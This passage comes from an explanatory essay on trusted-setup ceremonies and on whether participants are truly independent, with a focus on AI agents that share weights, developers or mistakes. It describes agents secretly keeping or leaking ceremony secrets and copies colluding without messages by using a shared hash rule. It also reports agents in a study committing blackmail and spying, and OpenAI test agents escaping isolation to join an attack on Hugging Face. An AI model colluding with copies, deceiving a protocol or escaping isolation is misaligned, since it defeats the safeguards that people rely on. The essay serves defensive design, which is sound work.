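|---|---|
| 13 January to 13 March | 3 |
| 13 March to 1 April | no new sign-ins |
| 1 to 16 April | closed for special contributions |
| 16 to 25 April | 128 |
| 25 April to 8 May | 64 |
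| 8 to 25 May | 32 |
| 25 May to 27 June | 16 |
| 27 June to the end | 8 |

An attacker with many accounts could have crowded out honest contributors. Everyone who had signed in waited in a virtual lobby, with the page open and the computer awake, and the server picked the next contributor at random. If the attacker had kept 999 accounts in the lobby, an honest visitor would have waited 1,000 turns on average, or about 33 hours at two minutes a turn. The organisers therefore blocked accounts that signed in or contacted the server too often. This also blocked some honest people, so the organisers cleared the blocklist four times to let them back in.

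Afterwards, the Ethereum Foundation reported that many contributions had come from linked addresses controlled by single entities. It described its sign-in rules as "minor impediments" to people who wanted to contribute repeatedly, and advised against using the list of contributors for airdrops (free distributions of tokens). Hope of an airdrop may explain much of the repetition, since someone who has made one honest contribution gains no security from making another.

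The Foundation argued that the repeat contributions still added entropy and so did not weaken the result. Its conclusion is right, but the contributions would have been harmless even if they had added no entropy, for example if a script had used the same publicly known number every time.

Because of the repetition, there were fewer than 141,416 independent participants. But even if the average operator made 100 contributions, there would have been about 1,400 operators. That is far more than in the earlier example, where the common cause was the larger part of the risk once there were more than about ten participants. A flaw in popular software is therefore a more serious concern than repeat contributors, provided that some of the operators were honest.

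### Moltbook's agents and their owners

Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026 and soon reported 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz found the forum's database exposed and counted about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. According to *Hacking Moltbook*, anyone could register millions of agents with a simple loop, and the site did not check whether an "agent" was an AI.

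Ownership was even more concentrated than the average indicates. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Gal Nagli of Wiz had told his agent to register a million users. If the total of 1.5 million included those users, one person accounted for two thirds of the agents.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found that activity on the forum was also concentrated, with four accounts writing 32% of all comments over two weeks. The four posted within fractions of a second of one another, and their share fell to 0.5% after the platform intervened. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found at least one sign of a shared operator for 3,734 of 27,270 agents (13.7%), such as identical posts, closely matched activity or names that differed only by a number. One message appeared 2,411 times under 136 names. The 13.7% figure probably underestimates shared control,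 because an operator who varied the names, wording and timing would leave none of these signs.

*Form Without Function* (2026) examined 106,916 accounts on the social network X that owners had linked to their agents. It found that 99.99% of them controlled exactly one agent, and inferred that there were no bot farms. But it classed 71.1% of the accounts as ghost accounts, and the median account had no followers. One person can open many empty X accounts and link a different agent to each, so the finding is weak evidence that each agent had a different owner. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) also reports that linking was optional, and shows a Moltbook home page listing more than 2.8 million agents.

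If all 1.5 million agents had contributed to a setup ceremony, which needs only one honest participant, 17,000 separate owners would still have been plenty, although many of their agents might have run the same AI model. In a vote with one ballot per agent, Nagli's million agents would have outnumbered all the others combined.

For a short time, one operator could have controlled every agent on Moltbook. The exposed database included the keys to every account, and Wiz found that anyone with them could fully impersonate any agent. The maintainer fixed the vulnerabilities on 31 January and 1 February, after Wiz reported them.

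### Bridges with fewer key-holders than keys

One party can gain control of many participants without using false names. Sometimes the participants are real and publicly known, but one party runs their machines or holds their permissions. Two of the clearest cases involve bridges, services that lock coins on one blockchain and issue matching tokens on another.

The Ronin bridge, which served the video game Axie Infinity, had nine validators and needed five signatures to release funds. The game's developer, Sky Mavis, ran four of the validators. The fifth signature came from a validator run by Axie DAO, an organisation of players and investors. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains that Axie DAO had allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf in November 2021, to help with heavy traffic. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission.

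In March 2022, an attacker who had broken into Sky Mavis's systems used this permission to get the fifth signature. He took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a token tied to the dollar, and nobody noticed for six days. Ronin's *Back to Building* traces the break-in to one employee whom the attacker had deceived. Fortune (2022) reported that the attacker controlled four Ronin validators and the one linked to Axie DAO. Compromising one company was therefore enough to get all five signatures needed for the theft.

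Ronin's team at first blamed the small number of validators and planned to add more, which would have helped only if other parties ran them. The team also raised the threshold to eight of nine signatures. This did help, because an attacker inside Sky Mavis would then have needed three more signatures. Requiring all nine would have protected the bridge from theft as long as one validator was honest, but a single broken machine could have frozen everyone's money. Sky Mavis had originally chosen a threshold of five because some validators had trouble keeping up with the network.

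Multichain had even less separation. It used multi-party computation, which splits a signing key among several machines so that none of them holds all of it. But The Block reported that the machines ran under the personal cloud account of Multichain's chief executive, known as Zhaojun. Chinese police arrested him in May 2023 and confiscated his computers and phones, and his colleagues lost access to the servers. In early July, somebody moved more than $125 million out of the bridge. Multichain's statement, quoted in DL News' *Crypto bridge Multichain says it’s ceasing operations after CEO and sister arrested*, did not establish who moved the money.

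One of Multichain's customers sued, arguing in *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (Singapore High Court, 2024) that the user agreement had promised machines "incapable of one-person control". The judgment records that Multichain had publicly admitted that its chief executive controlled the assets. But Multichain did not defend the case, so the judge relied mainly on the customer's account and made no finding on whether it was true.

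The signatures were valid in both cases, so checking them would not have revealed the problem. The security researcher Mikko Ohtamaa told DL News that auditors should check both the code and which legal entities control the keys. He thought it would have been easy to discover that Multichain relied on a single cloud account or company.

### What fees, histories and reputations show

One person can pay a participation fee many times, so payment doesn't prove that participants are different people. If 141,416 people each paid a dollar, an attacker could outnumber them for about $141,000, which is not much when billions are at stake. A higher fee would deter attackers more, but it would also drive away honest volunteers.

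An account's history shows that somebody used it. Requiring a history makes it hard to create thousands of suitable accounts overnight, but people who already own many old accounts can use them all, and others can buy them. The linked addresses in the KZG ceremony show that requiring only a few transactions does little to stop one person from using many accounts.

Public reputations are better evidence that participants are different people. The teams behind the fourteen special contributions had documented their work under real reputations, and the Ethereum Foundation argued that one conspirator was unlikely to have faked or recruited them all. It also argued that contributions involving large groups were harder to fake. A known person also has something to lose if a deception is discovered. But reputations do not rule out collusion, and checking them takes too much work for a ceremony with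 thousands of participants.

### Proof of personhood

Proof-of-personhood systems try to give each person one identity. *Proof-of-Personhood*, by Borge, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues, proposed the idea for cryptocurrencies, as an alternative to giving influence to whoever has the most computing power or coins. *Personhood credentials*, by Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), describes a version for the wider internet. An issuer, such as a government, gives each eligible person at most one credential. The holder can then prove to a website that she has one without revealing who she is. She has a single pseudonym at each website, so the website can stop her from registering twice. Her pseudonym is different at every website, so websites cannot combine their records to track her.

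Such credentials depend on two things that Adler and colleagues say AI systems cannot do: pass as a person offline and break modern cryptography. Douceur's result still applies to these credentials, because the issuer is a central authority. A corrupt issuer could create any number of false people. Each issuer enforces the one-per-person limit separately, so a ceremony that accepted credentials from five issuers might admit the same person five times. Adler and colleagues also warn that people could steal credentials or buy them illegally.

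The check itself worked on Idena, a blockchain launched in August 2019. Every one to three weeks, all participants worldwide had to solve six picture puzzles simultaneously, within two minutes. This met Douceur's requirement for simultaneous tests, with human attention as the scarce resource. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) reports that bots failed to create accounts and that hardly anyone could manage more than one, with a maximum of perhaps three.

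Operators got around Idena's test by paying people in local currency to solve the puzzles, and kept the keys to the accounts themselves. One operator told Idena's team about finding more than 500 willing people, and another had over 1,400 paid accounts in Indonesia. The median reward was $14 for about fifteen minutes' work. Ohlhaver and colleagues put the median hourly wage in Indonesia at $0.72, so an operator could pay the local rate and keep most of the reward.

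By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least 40% of the accounts, and three of them controlled about 19%. To discourage the sale of accounts, Idena locked up a fifth of each account's rewards, and a seller who kept the key could withdraw this money and destroy the account. But this did not stop operators from renting people's participation, round after round. Transaction records did not show which participants were exploited workers and which had knowingly joined a pool. The findings are more credible because two of the three authors had an interest in Idena's success. Nikulin founded it, and Berman holds its tokens.

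The 23 entities made up less than 0.6% of the separate entities on the network, so there were more than 3,800 in total. A ceremony among Idena's users could therefore have been secure even though Idena's votes were in danger of capture. A hired worker could also contribute honestly if she ran her own client and deleted her secret. But some of Idena's operators gave their workers modified software that hid the keys, and an operator who supplied a similar client for a ceremony could have kept every worker's secret.

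Adler and colleagues suggest that credentials could also link several AI agents to the person they act for, without revealing who that person is. Ceremony organisers could then count someone who registered a million agents as one participant. But the organisers still would not know whether participants were following someone else's instructions. A company could tell a hundred employees to enter one agent each, giving it a hundred valid credentials while it made every decision.

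## Many instances of one AI model

Suppose a hundred unconnected people each enter an AI agent in a setup ceremony, and all the agents run on the same model. Each operator controls only one participant, so there are no Sybil identities. But the agents share weights, the numbers learned in training that largely determine how a model behaves. A harmful tendency in those weights could make all hundred contributions fail.

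This matters less if an agent only starts an ordinary client and cannot read the client's memory or files, because the model never handles the secret. The cases below assume agents that write their own client, pick the secret or fully control the computer.

### What two AI participants can share

Two agents can also have the same developer, instructions, operator or serving company. The developer trains the weights and can replace them with an update. The serving company runs the model on its own computers, so it can read or alter the text that passes through them.

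| Case | What the participants share | What could defeat them together |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one operator | Everything, in the usual arrangement | The operator, the developer, the serving company or a tendency in the weights |
| One model, rival operators | Weights, developer and often the serving company | Any of these three |
| Two fine-tuned descendants of one base model | Ancestry | A tendency that survived both rounds of fine-tuning |
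| Two developers with similar training data | Much of the text the models learned from | A habit that both models picked up from it |
| One model trained on another's outputs | Some of the first model's behaviour | A tendency that the outputs passed on |

Having rival companies run the agents protects against a single operator ordering them all to retain their secrets. Two competing companies are unlikely to conspire, and each can write its own instructions and inspect its own machine. But if they reach the model through its developer's servers, the developer could collect any secret that appears in the agents' text. They can avoid this by downloading an open-weight model and running it themselves, though every copy still has the same weights.

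Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) can leave most of the model's behaviour intact. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared a text-only version of Meta's Llama with a related version that reads images. When both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time.

Outsiders may not know that two models are related. Kim and colleagues found an even closer match between Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer. The two gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no public statement linking them. The models could share an ancestor, or one could have been trained on the other's outputs. Tests of model lineage are needed to settle such cases.

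The table is not a ranking from worst to best, since one person who runs ten unrelated models still counts as a single participant.

### The argument for counting copies as one

If a model's weights dispose it to save its secret for somebody else, every instance in the same situation has the same disposition. Ana's copy and Ben's copy would be dishonest for the same reason, so if Ana learns that her copy leaked its secret, she should think it much more likely that Ben's did too.

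Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model is disposed to leak in ceremonies, in which case every instance leaks. Otherwise, each instance fails independently one time in a thousand. A single instance then fails with probability 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 1.1%. The probability that a thousand instances all fail is 1.0%, so the other 999 copies remove little of the risk.

The formula for a common cause applies here again, with the disposition as the cause. The argument assumes that the disposition makes failure practically certain and that it has the same effect in every instance's situation. Random sampling weakens the first assumption, and differences in instructions and context weaken the second.

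### How much repeated runs differ

Language models generate text partly at random, so two instances with identical instructions can act differently. If each instance leaks with probability q, and the instances differ only through independent random sampling, all N leak with probability q^N.

| Chance that one instance leaks | All 10 leak | All 100 leak | All 1,000 leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.00003 | about 10⁻⁴⁶ |
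| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

A model that leaks 90% of the time would be a terrible choice for a single participant, but a hundred copies of it would almost certainly include an honest one. If the model leaked 99.9% of the time, all hundred copies would probably leak. It takes a lot of testing to tell these two rates apart. A model with the 90% rate would leak in all of thirty test runs about one time in 24, so that result would not show that copies are useless.

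Repeated runs of the same model vary, even at temperature zero. In *WatchPoint*'s (2026) tests of coding agents, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) changed between pass and fail when the same model tried them again. For a second model, the figure was 12.7%.

When several runs of one model fail, they often fail in the same way. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) asked models to follow paths in pictures and report a sequence of eight colours. When two runs of one model both failed on a picture, they gave the same wrong sequence in 42% to 74% of cases, depending on the model, even though a very large number of sequences were possible.

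Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, separated the random part of a model's error from the part that all its instances share. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models to questions asking for rough estimates of quantities. For any given question, the instances' deviations from their model's average answer were practically uncorrelated, as expected from independent sampling. Across all the questions, however, the errors of two instances of one model had a correlation of 0.906, because the model's average answer was far off on many questions and every instance shared that error.

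Averaging thirty instances reduced the error of a single one by a median of only 1.7%. The reduction would have been 74% to 79% if the model's answers had been scattered evenly around the truth. Raising the temperature changed the groups' error by at most about 1%. The objection from random sampling is right that instances vary randomly, but randomness accounted for little of the error in these tests.

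Instances of one model may differ more in long tasks. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran models at least 30 times on most questions and measured what share of their error came from variation between runs. The share is 0 if a model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes follow no consistent pattern. It rose with the length of the model's reasoning on science questions, programming tasks and multiple-choice questions about AI safety. Claude Sonnet 4 answered a question about being disconnected differently in nearly every run. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but tended to be less consistent on the hardest.

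Variation between runs protects a ceremony only if some of the runs are honest. If an instance might either email its secret to an attacker or post it in a public log, the secret leaks in both cases. An instance that intends to save its secret might accidentally lose it, though, which protects the ceremony just as well as honesty would. None of these studies measured how often a model would leak a ceremony secret, so we don't know which row of the table applies.

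### How copies could coordinate without messages

A dishonest volunteer in a large ceremony gains nothing by saving her secret number unless everyone else saves theirs. If the others are a thousand strangers she cannot talk to, she has little reason to bother. But an instance that knows the other participants are copies of itself can expect them to reason the same way, so if it decides to save its secret number, they probably will too.

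Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound in a prisoner's dilemma between identical twins, since one twin's choice does not cause the other's. For a ceremony's security, it matters only whether models act on the reasoning. Some evidence suggests that models treat copies as a special case. In the coordination-game experiments in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 produced a total of 176,669 sentences of reasoning when asked to choose differently from a copy, compared with 107,968 when the partner was a person. The longer reasoning does not show that the model succeeded at the task.

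The copies would also have to bring their secrets together in one place. They could do this without sending messages if each copy calculated its secret from the published list using a rule the others could guess, such as a standard hash of the list. The doctored program in the earlier example worked the same way, but here nobody would have to plant the rule. The copies would not need to agree on the rule exactly. Each participant's secret can be tested separately against their published h^t, so a copy that thought of twenty plausible rules could check them all against a thousand participants with 20,000 tests.

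Copies can also act together without reasoning about one another, if each applies the same rule to the same input. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) put four separate instances in a group and asked each whether to participate in an activity. The group did best if a third of its members took part. The instances could not communicate, and each prompt included an identifier, a long random number unrelated to the task.

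Instances of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to participate if their identifier fell in the lowest third of its possible range. When each instance had its own random identifier, this rule worked about as well as independent random choices. When all four instances in a group received the same identifier, 91% of the GPT-6 Sol groups and 88% of the Gemini groups were unanimous, compared with the 19% and 22% expected from independent choices. The published losses imply that all four participated in roughly 30% of groups, which would happen about 1% of the time if each chose independently with probability 1/3.

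Telling the instances to choose at random and independently of each other only partly solved the problem. Groups with a shared identifier were still unanimous 61% of the time for GPT-6 Sol and 69% for Gemini, compared with the 18% and 40% expected if the choices had been independent.

Using models from different developers might not have helped either. On a set of test identifiers, GPT-6 Sol and the Gemini models made the same choice 91% to 95% of the time for most targets, apparently because they had arrived at the same rule. Ezaki and colleagues did not test mixed groups, however.

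*Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context* (2026) studied collective patterns across separate calls to four models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each call received its own current state, its neighbours' states and a rule or goal, but no history. Ceremony participants are in a similar position, since each receives the list the previous one published. These experiments make it hard to assume that instances without a communication channel will act independently, although none involved agents trying to defeat a safeguard.

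### Different instructions and contexts

Rival operators give their agents different instructions, and an agent's behaviour depends on what it has read as well as on its weights. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) had models reason several times about the same uncertain situation, such as which player in a game of Werewolf was the werewolf. Reasoning from one instance helped predict what another instance believed, but an instance's own reasoning generally predicted its beliefs better, sometimes by a wide margin. Instances with the same weights therefore start with similar beliefs, but those beliefs can diverge.

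A difference in context helps only if it affects the decision. Ezaki and colleagues also gave each of the four instances a different identifier, using a common type that begins with the time of creation. The leading digits were the same and put every identifier in the lowest third of the range. Participation rose to 95% for GPT-6 Sol and 93% for Gemini, almost three times the target. Similarly, a hundred ceremony agents with different names, owners and writing styles could make the same choice if it depends on something in the ceremony instructions they all read.

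An attacker can exploit this by running the same model privately, trying thousands of misleading messages on it, and sending the ceremony's participants the one that most reliably makes it reveal a secret. With human volunteers, he would have to test his message on other people and hope that the volunteers reacted similarly. Private instructions from rival operators make these tests less reliable, because he cannot reproduce each agent's full context. This is a good reason to count the same model under ten rival operators as more than one participant, though probably fewer than ten.

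### Mistakes that different models share

Different models don't share weights, but they may still fail in the same ways. Kim and colleagues looked at questions that two models both got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. This excludes agreement that comes from both models being right.

| | Helm leaderboard | Hugging Face leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
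| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 60% | 42% |
| Expected from random wrong answers | 33% | 13% |
| Increase if the developer is the same | 2.2 points | 6.6 points |

A shared architecture added 7.6 points on the Hugging Face leaderboard. On Helm, a one-standard-deviation increase in the accuracy of one model in an average pair was associated with an increase of about 5.5 points, more than twice the effect of a shared developer. Some overlap is unsurprising because certain wrong answers are more tempting than others, but the trend makes it harder to find participants that are both accurate and different.

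Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the joint rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the chance that both models are wrong if their errors are independent, and the second is the increase due to correlation. If each model is wrong 20% of the time and ρ is 0.36, both are wrong together 9.8% of the time. Reducing ρ to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%, while keeping ρ at 0.36 and reducing both error rates to 15% lowers it to 6.8%.

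Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern in 15 open-weight models from five families. They used probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, joint errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. For a pair of participants, reliability can therefore matter more than having different developers, although common causes matter more in a long list.

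Differences in how models construct their answers may predict shared errors better than developers' names do. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compressed pairs of responses from 38 models to open-ended questions. Two responses with common patterns take up less space when compressed together than two with little in common. After adjusting for length, the mix of characters, meaning and accuracy, they found that less similar pairs of models gave the same wrong answers less often on all ten benchmarks. The average correlation was modest, at −0.22. Groups of five models chosen for their differences on this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups.

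### Nine judges and two effective votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families as a panel of judges. Each decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority choice of 100 people. Across 1,000 items, the judges were wrong 28% to 36% of the time, and the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391.

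To express this as a number of independent votes, suppose each of k judges has an error with variance v, and every pair has correlation r. The average of their errors has variance

v × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

The average of n independent errors has variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If r is 0, n equals k, and if r is 1, n equals 1. Kohli's nine judges count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. By the same formula, the thirty instances in Fortuna and Bertalanič's study count as 1.10 independent answers. Thirty different models, with the correlation of 0.591 found in that study, would count as 1.65.

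Choosing one judge from each family did not help. The seven best judges, one per family, were worth 1.93 votes, and in each of the three most strongly correlated pairs, the two judges came from different families. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature left the full panel worth between 2.15 and 2.18 votes. But Kohli made each change for all nine judges at once, so the experiment does not show what happens when different judges receive different instructions. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the panel's worth to 1.94 votes.

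Human annotators are not independent either. Kohli estimates that ten of them provided between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on three similar sets of items. Some items were ambiguous, so a judge that disagreed with the majority was not always clearly mistaken. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine models still provided only 2.67 effective votes.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, the expected number would have been about 0.04. The count of shared failures is more relevant to a one-honest guarantee than the number of effective votes, because the guarantee fails only when every participant fails.

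The formula cannot replace the count, because it describes the variance of an average. If Kohli's panel were 2.18 independent judges, each wrong 32.5% of the time, they would all be wrong on about 86 items, but the real number is 51. In other cases the formula is far too optimistic. In the earlier example, twenty participants each fail half the time, and a common cause defeats everyone once in a thousand times. The correlation between two participants is only about 0.001, so they count as 19.6 effective votes. This suggests that all of them fail together about once in 800,000 times, when they actually do so once in a thousand.

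### When every model is wrong

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often every model gets the same question wrong. On 330 competition mathematics questions, 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. Because there were so few such questions, the uncertainty range is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%. A mistake in the answer key would also make every model look wrong.

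Chen then tried to predict this rate from the correlations between pairs of models. A statistical model fitted to every pair predicted 2.3%, less than half the real figure. A simpler one, fitted to the average correlation, was accurate for groups of two but too low by a factor of about 2.5 for all 67. Chen also proved that pairwise correlations cannot determine the all-wrong rate for three or more models, as the coin tosses of Ana, Ben and Chloe illustrated. The gap is probably due to a small set of questions that every model gets wrong, which correspond to the common cause c.

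The all-wrong rate depended heavily on how the models had to answer.

| Task | Questions | Every model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, open answers | 330 | 17 (5.2%) |
| Programming | 63 | 5 (7.9%) |
| Science, multiple choice | 130 | 0 |
| Science, open answers | 79 | 10 (12.7%) |

Both science rows use questions from the same benchmark. With multiple choice, a model that does not know the answer can still guess it. If 52 models each guessed independently among four options, they would all be wrong only about three times in ten million. A correct guess is much less likely on open-ended questions.

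An agent has only two options for its secret, to delete it or keep it, so an occasional random departure from the usual behaviour could be enough to save the ceremony. Random variation is less likely to help agents find an obscure fault in the client's random number generator, and a thousand agents that do not know what to look for may all miss it. Similarly, when AI agents wrote programs, many of the programs contained the same geometrical mistake.

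### Shared mistakes and shared dishonesty

A shared mistake can defeat a ceremony even if every participant intends to be honest. If every model wrongly believes that closing a program erases its memory, every agent may leave its secret behind. The studies of correlated answers show that models from different developers can share misconceptions of this kind, although none of them tested this one.

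These studies measure whether models make the same mistakes, not whether they are dishonest together. A dishonest agent knows what the protocol requires and does something else. Two models could both accept the same bribe even if they make quite different mistakes in mathematics, and models that share most of their mistakes might never leak a secret. Hard questions, misleading options and faulty answer keys all make test errors overlap, but they give an agent no reason to cheat in a ceremony. Developers also train their models against misconduct, and nobody knows whether this training makes the remaining misconduct more or less alike across models. Kohli's 2.18 votes therefore cannot be converted into a number of honest participants. The studies do undermine the assumption that models from different companies fail independently.

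Anthropic's study of agentic misalignment, reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), placed models in invented workplaces where they met obstacles to their goals. Models from every major developer in the study were willing to commit acts such as blackmail or corporate spying in at least some cases. Different developers' models can therefore share a form of misconduct, but this does not show that they would all commit it on the same occasion, which is what would break a guarantee that relies on at least one honest participant.

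In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main period of the attack quickly joined in. A summary with the same title (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes most of the activity to one internal model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol.

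Different tasks and separate machines did not stop the agents from acting together once they could communicate. Because they could recruit one another, the 90% does not measure how often separate instances would choose misconduct on their own. At most 53 of the 533 agents failed to join quickly. One of them would have been enough to secure a ceremony, provided that it had contributed honestly and was not merely slow to join.

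## Tests for whether AI participants are separate

An organiser who admits AI agents to a setup ceremony cannot directly test whether the agents are independent. She can test whether their models have unrelated weights, whether different people or companies control them, and whether they run on different machines. If the answer to any of these is no, she has found a common cause, but agents that pass all three tests may still fail together.

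### Comparing two sets of weights

A model trained from scratch starts with random weights, the numbers that training adjusts, while a fine-tuned model starts with another model's trained weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to test whether two models are related. The null hypothesis is that the two models' weights are statistically independent, which is true whenever the developers drew the starting weights separately. The test produces a p-value, the probability of a match at least as close as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true.

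To judge whether two models are separate, a tester needs to know how similar two unrelated models would look. Training hundreds of large models to find out would cost far too much, so Zhu and colleagues use a symmetry instead. Each layer of a model contains thousands of hidden units, which calculate intermediate values, and their order is arbitrary. Swapping two units together with all their connections leaves the model's answers unchanged. Every order is equally likely at the random start of training, and the usual training methods treat all units alike, so a shuffled copy of the finished model is as likely an outcome as the original.

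The simplest version of the test has three steps:

1. Measure how similar model A is to model B, comparing A's unit 1 with B's unit 1, and so on.
2. Shuffle A's hidden units at random and measure again. Repeat this 99 times.
3. Rank the original score among the shuffled ones. If the models are unrelated, it comes first with probability 1/100.

If B is a fine-tuned copy of A, B's unit 17 still resembles A's unit 17, and shuffling B's units destroys the match. Suppose each model has three units with a single weight each, which are 2, 5 and 9 in A and 3, 5 and 8 in B. The squared differences add up to 2 in the original order, and to 14, 26, 54, 56 and 72 in the other five. The original order matches best, but with only six orders this would happen by chance one time in six even if the models were unrelated. With ten units there are more than 3.6 million orders, so a chance result like this would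 be far less likely.

The p-values are exact whatever data the models were trained on. The proof requires assumptions about the training of only one of the two models, so a developer can test a stranger's model against her own without trusting the stranger's account of how it was trained.

A faster version pairs each unit in A with the unit in B that it most resembles, then checks whether paired units tend to have the same position in both models. If the models are unrelated, the pairing is a random shuffle, so the tester can calculate the p-value from a formula and combine results from all layers.

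Zhu and colleagues tried the tests on the 210 pairs formed by 21 public models with the same architecture, and the tests correctly identified all 69 related pairs. The faster version gave each of these a p-value of effectively zero, while the values for unrelated pairs were spread between 0 and 1, as they should be. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens (short pieces of text), more than a third of the amount used for its ancestor, Llama 2. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the company Mistral, descended from Meta's Llama 2.

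### Disguised copies

Someone who wants to hide a model's ancestry can fine-tune it and then reorder its hidden units. The reordering doesn't change how the model behaves, but unit 17 is now in a different position, so the tests above don't detect the ancestry.

Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test. In many current models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, called gate and up weights. The test pairs each unit in one model with a unit in the other, once by their gate values and once by their up values, then checks whether the two pairings agree. Anyone who reorders a model's units has to move both sets of weights together to keep its answers the same, so the pairings still agree if the models are related. If the models are unrelated, the pairings agree only by chance.

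This test lacks a mathematical proof, so its results are not exact p-values, but they behaved like p-values on the 141 unrelated pairs and were close to zero for every related pair. The researchers also tried to defeat the test by retraining layers of a Llama 2 descendant from scratch, one at a time, and it still detected the relationship in each of the 32 layers. The test also works on models of different sizes, and it identified which layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model Meta had reused in a smaller one.

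A more determined adversary might still evade detection. *modelDNA* (2026), which describes a quick scan for related models, notes that evasion attacks have defeated fingerprints that researchers had believed robust. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) propose a newer score that stayed the same under the disguises they tried, all of which preserved the model's behaviour. The score perfectly separated descendants from unrelated models in benchmarks on GPT-2 and other small networks. It also correctly classified three related and seven unrelated public Llama 2 checkpoints.

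### What counts as independent

Zhu and colleagues define two models as independent if they started from separate random numbers, even if both learned from the same data. Under this definition, two models are also independent if one is distilled from the other, meaning its developer trained it to imitate the other's outputs.

To check this, the researchers trained two models with the same architecture on the same dataset, changing only the initial weights and the order of the data. The tests showed no consistent sign of a relationship at any of four stages of training, which is the correct result under the definition.

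The definition suits a company that wants to know whether someone copied its weights, but it is too narrow for a ceremony. If two models were trained on the same dataset and a text in it taught one to save its secrets, it may well have taught the other to do the same. The test can detect that two agents run fine-tuned descendants of one base model, but not that their developers used similar data or that one model learned from another's outputs. *modelDNA* calls this last case, distillation, invisible to weight forensics "by construction". Models with unrelated weights can still give correlated answers.

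The tester also needs both models' weights. Google has not published text-unicorn's weights, for example, so outsiders cannot use the test to explain the close match Kim and colleagues found between that model and Writer's Palmyra X V3.

### Tracing a model through its answers

If an operator keeps a model's weights private, testers can still compare its answers with those of other models, but this can mislead. Zhu and colleagues found that CodeLlama, a descendant of Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 in its predictions than two unrelated models did.

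*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the order of the training data instead. A palimpsest is a parchment that someone has written over, leaving traces of the earlier text. Language models also retain traces of their training examples, and the traces of later examples tend to be stronger. Developers usually shuffle their data, so an unrelated model should not show stronger traces of the examples that came late in one particular training run.

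To find out whether a model descends from hers, a developer takes a random sample of her training examples and measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each one. She then checks whether this probability rises with the example's position in her training run. Because some texts are easier to predict than others, she can subtract the probabilities given by an unrelated model. Subtracting them cut the number of queries needed about tenfold. If she shuffled her data properly, the p-value is exact here too.

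The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of data. Kuditipudi and colleagues used 100,000 sequences of 64 tokens, or 6.4 million tokens, for descendants of the open model family Pythia, and a million sequences for most descendants of the OLMo family. (These numbers are from the paper's appendix. The main text appears to count sequences as tokens.) Across more than 40 fine-tuned models, the p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ for all but six. The three models that came closest to escaping detection had become much worse than their ancestors at predicting ordinary text, so an operator who evades the test this way ends up with a poor model.

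The test also exposed a labelling error in the documentation of a Pythia model that researchers often use to study training. The documentation listed a training dataset with duplicates removed, but the model's memory matched the order of the original dataset, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

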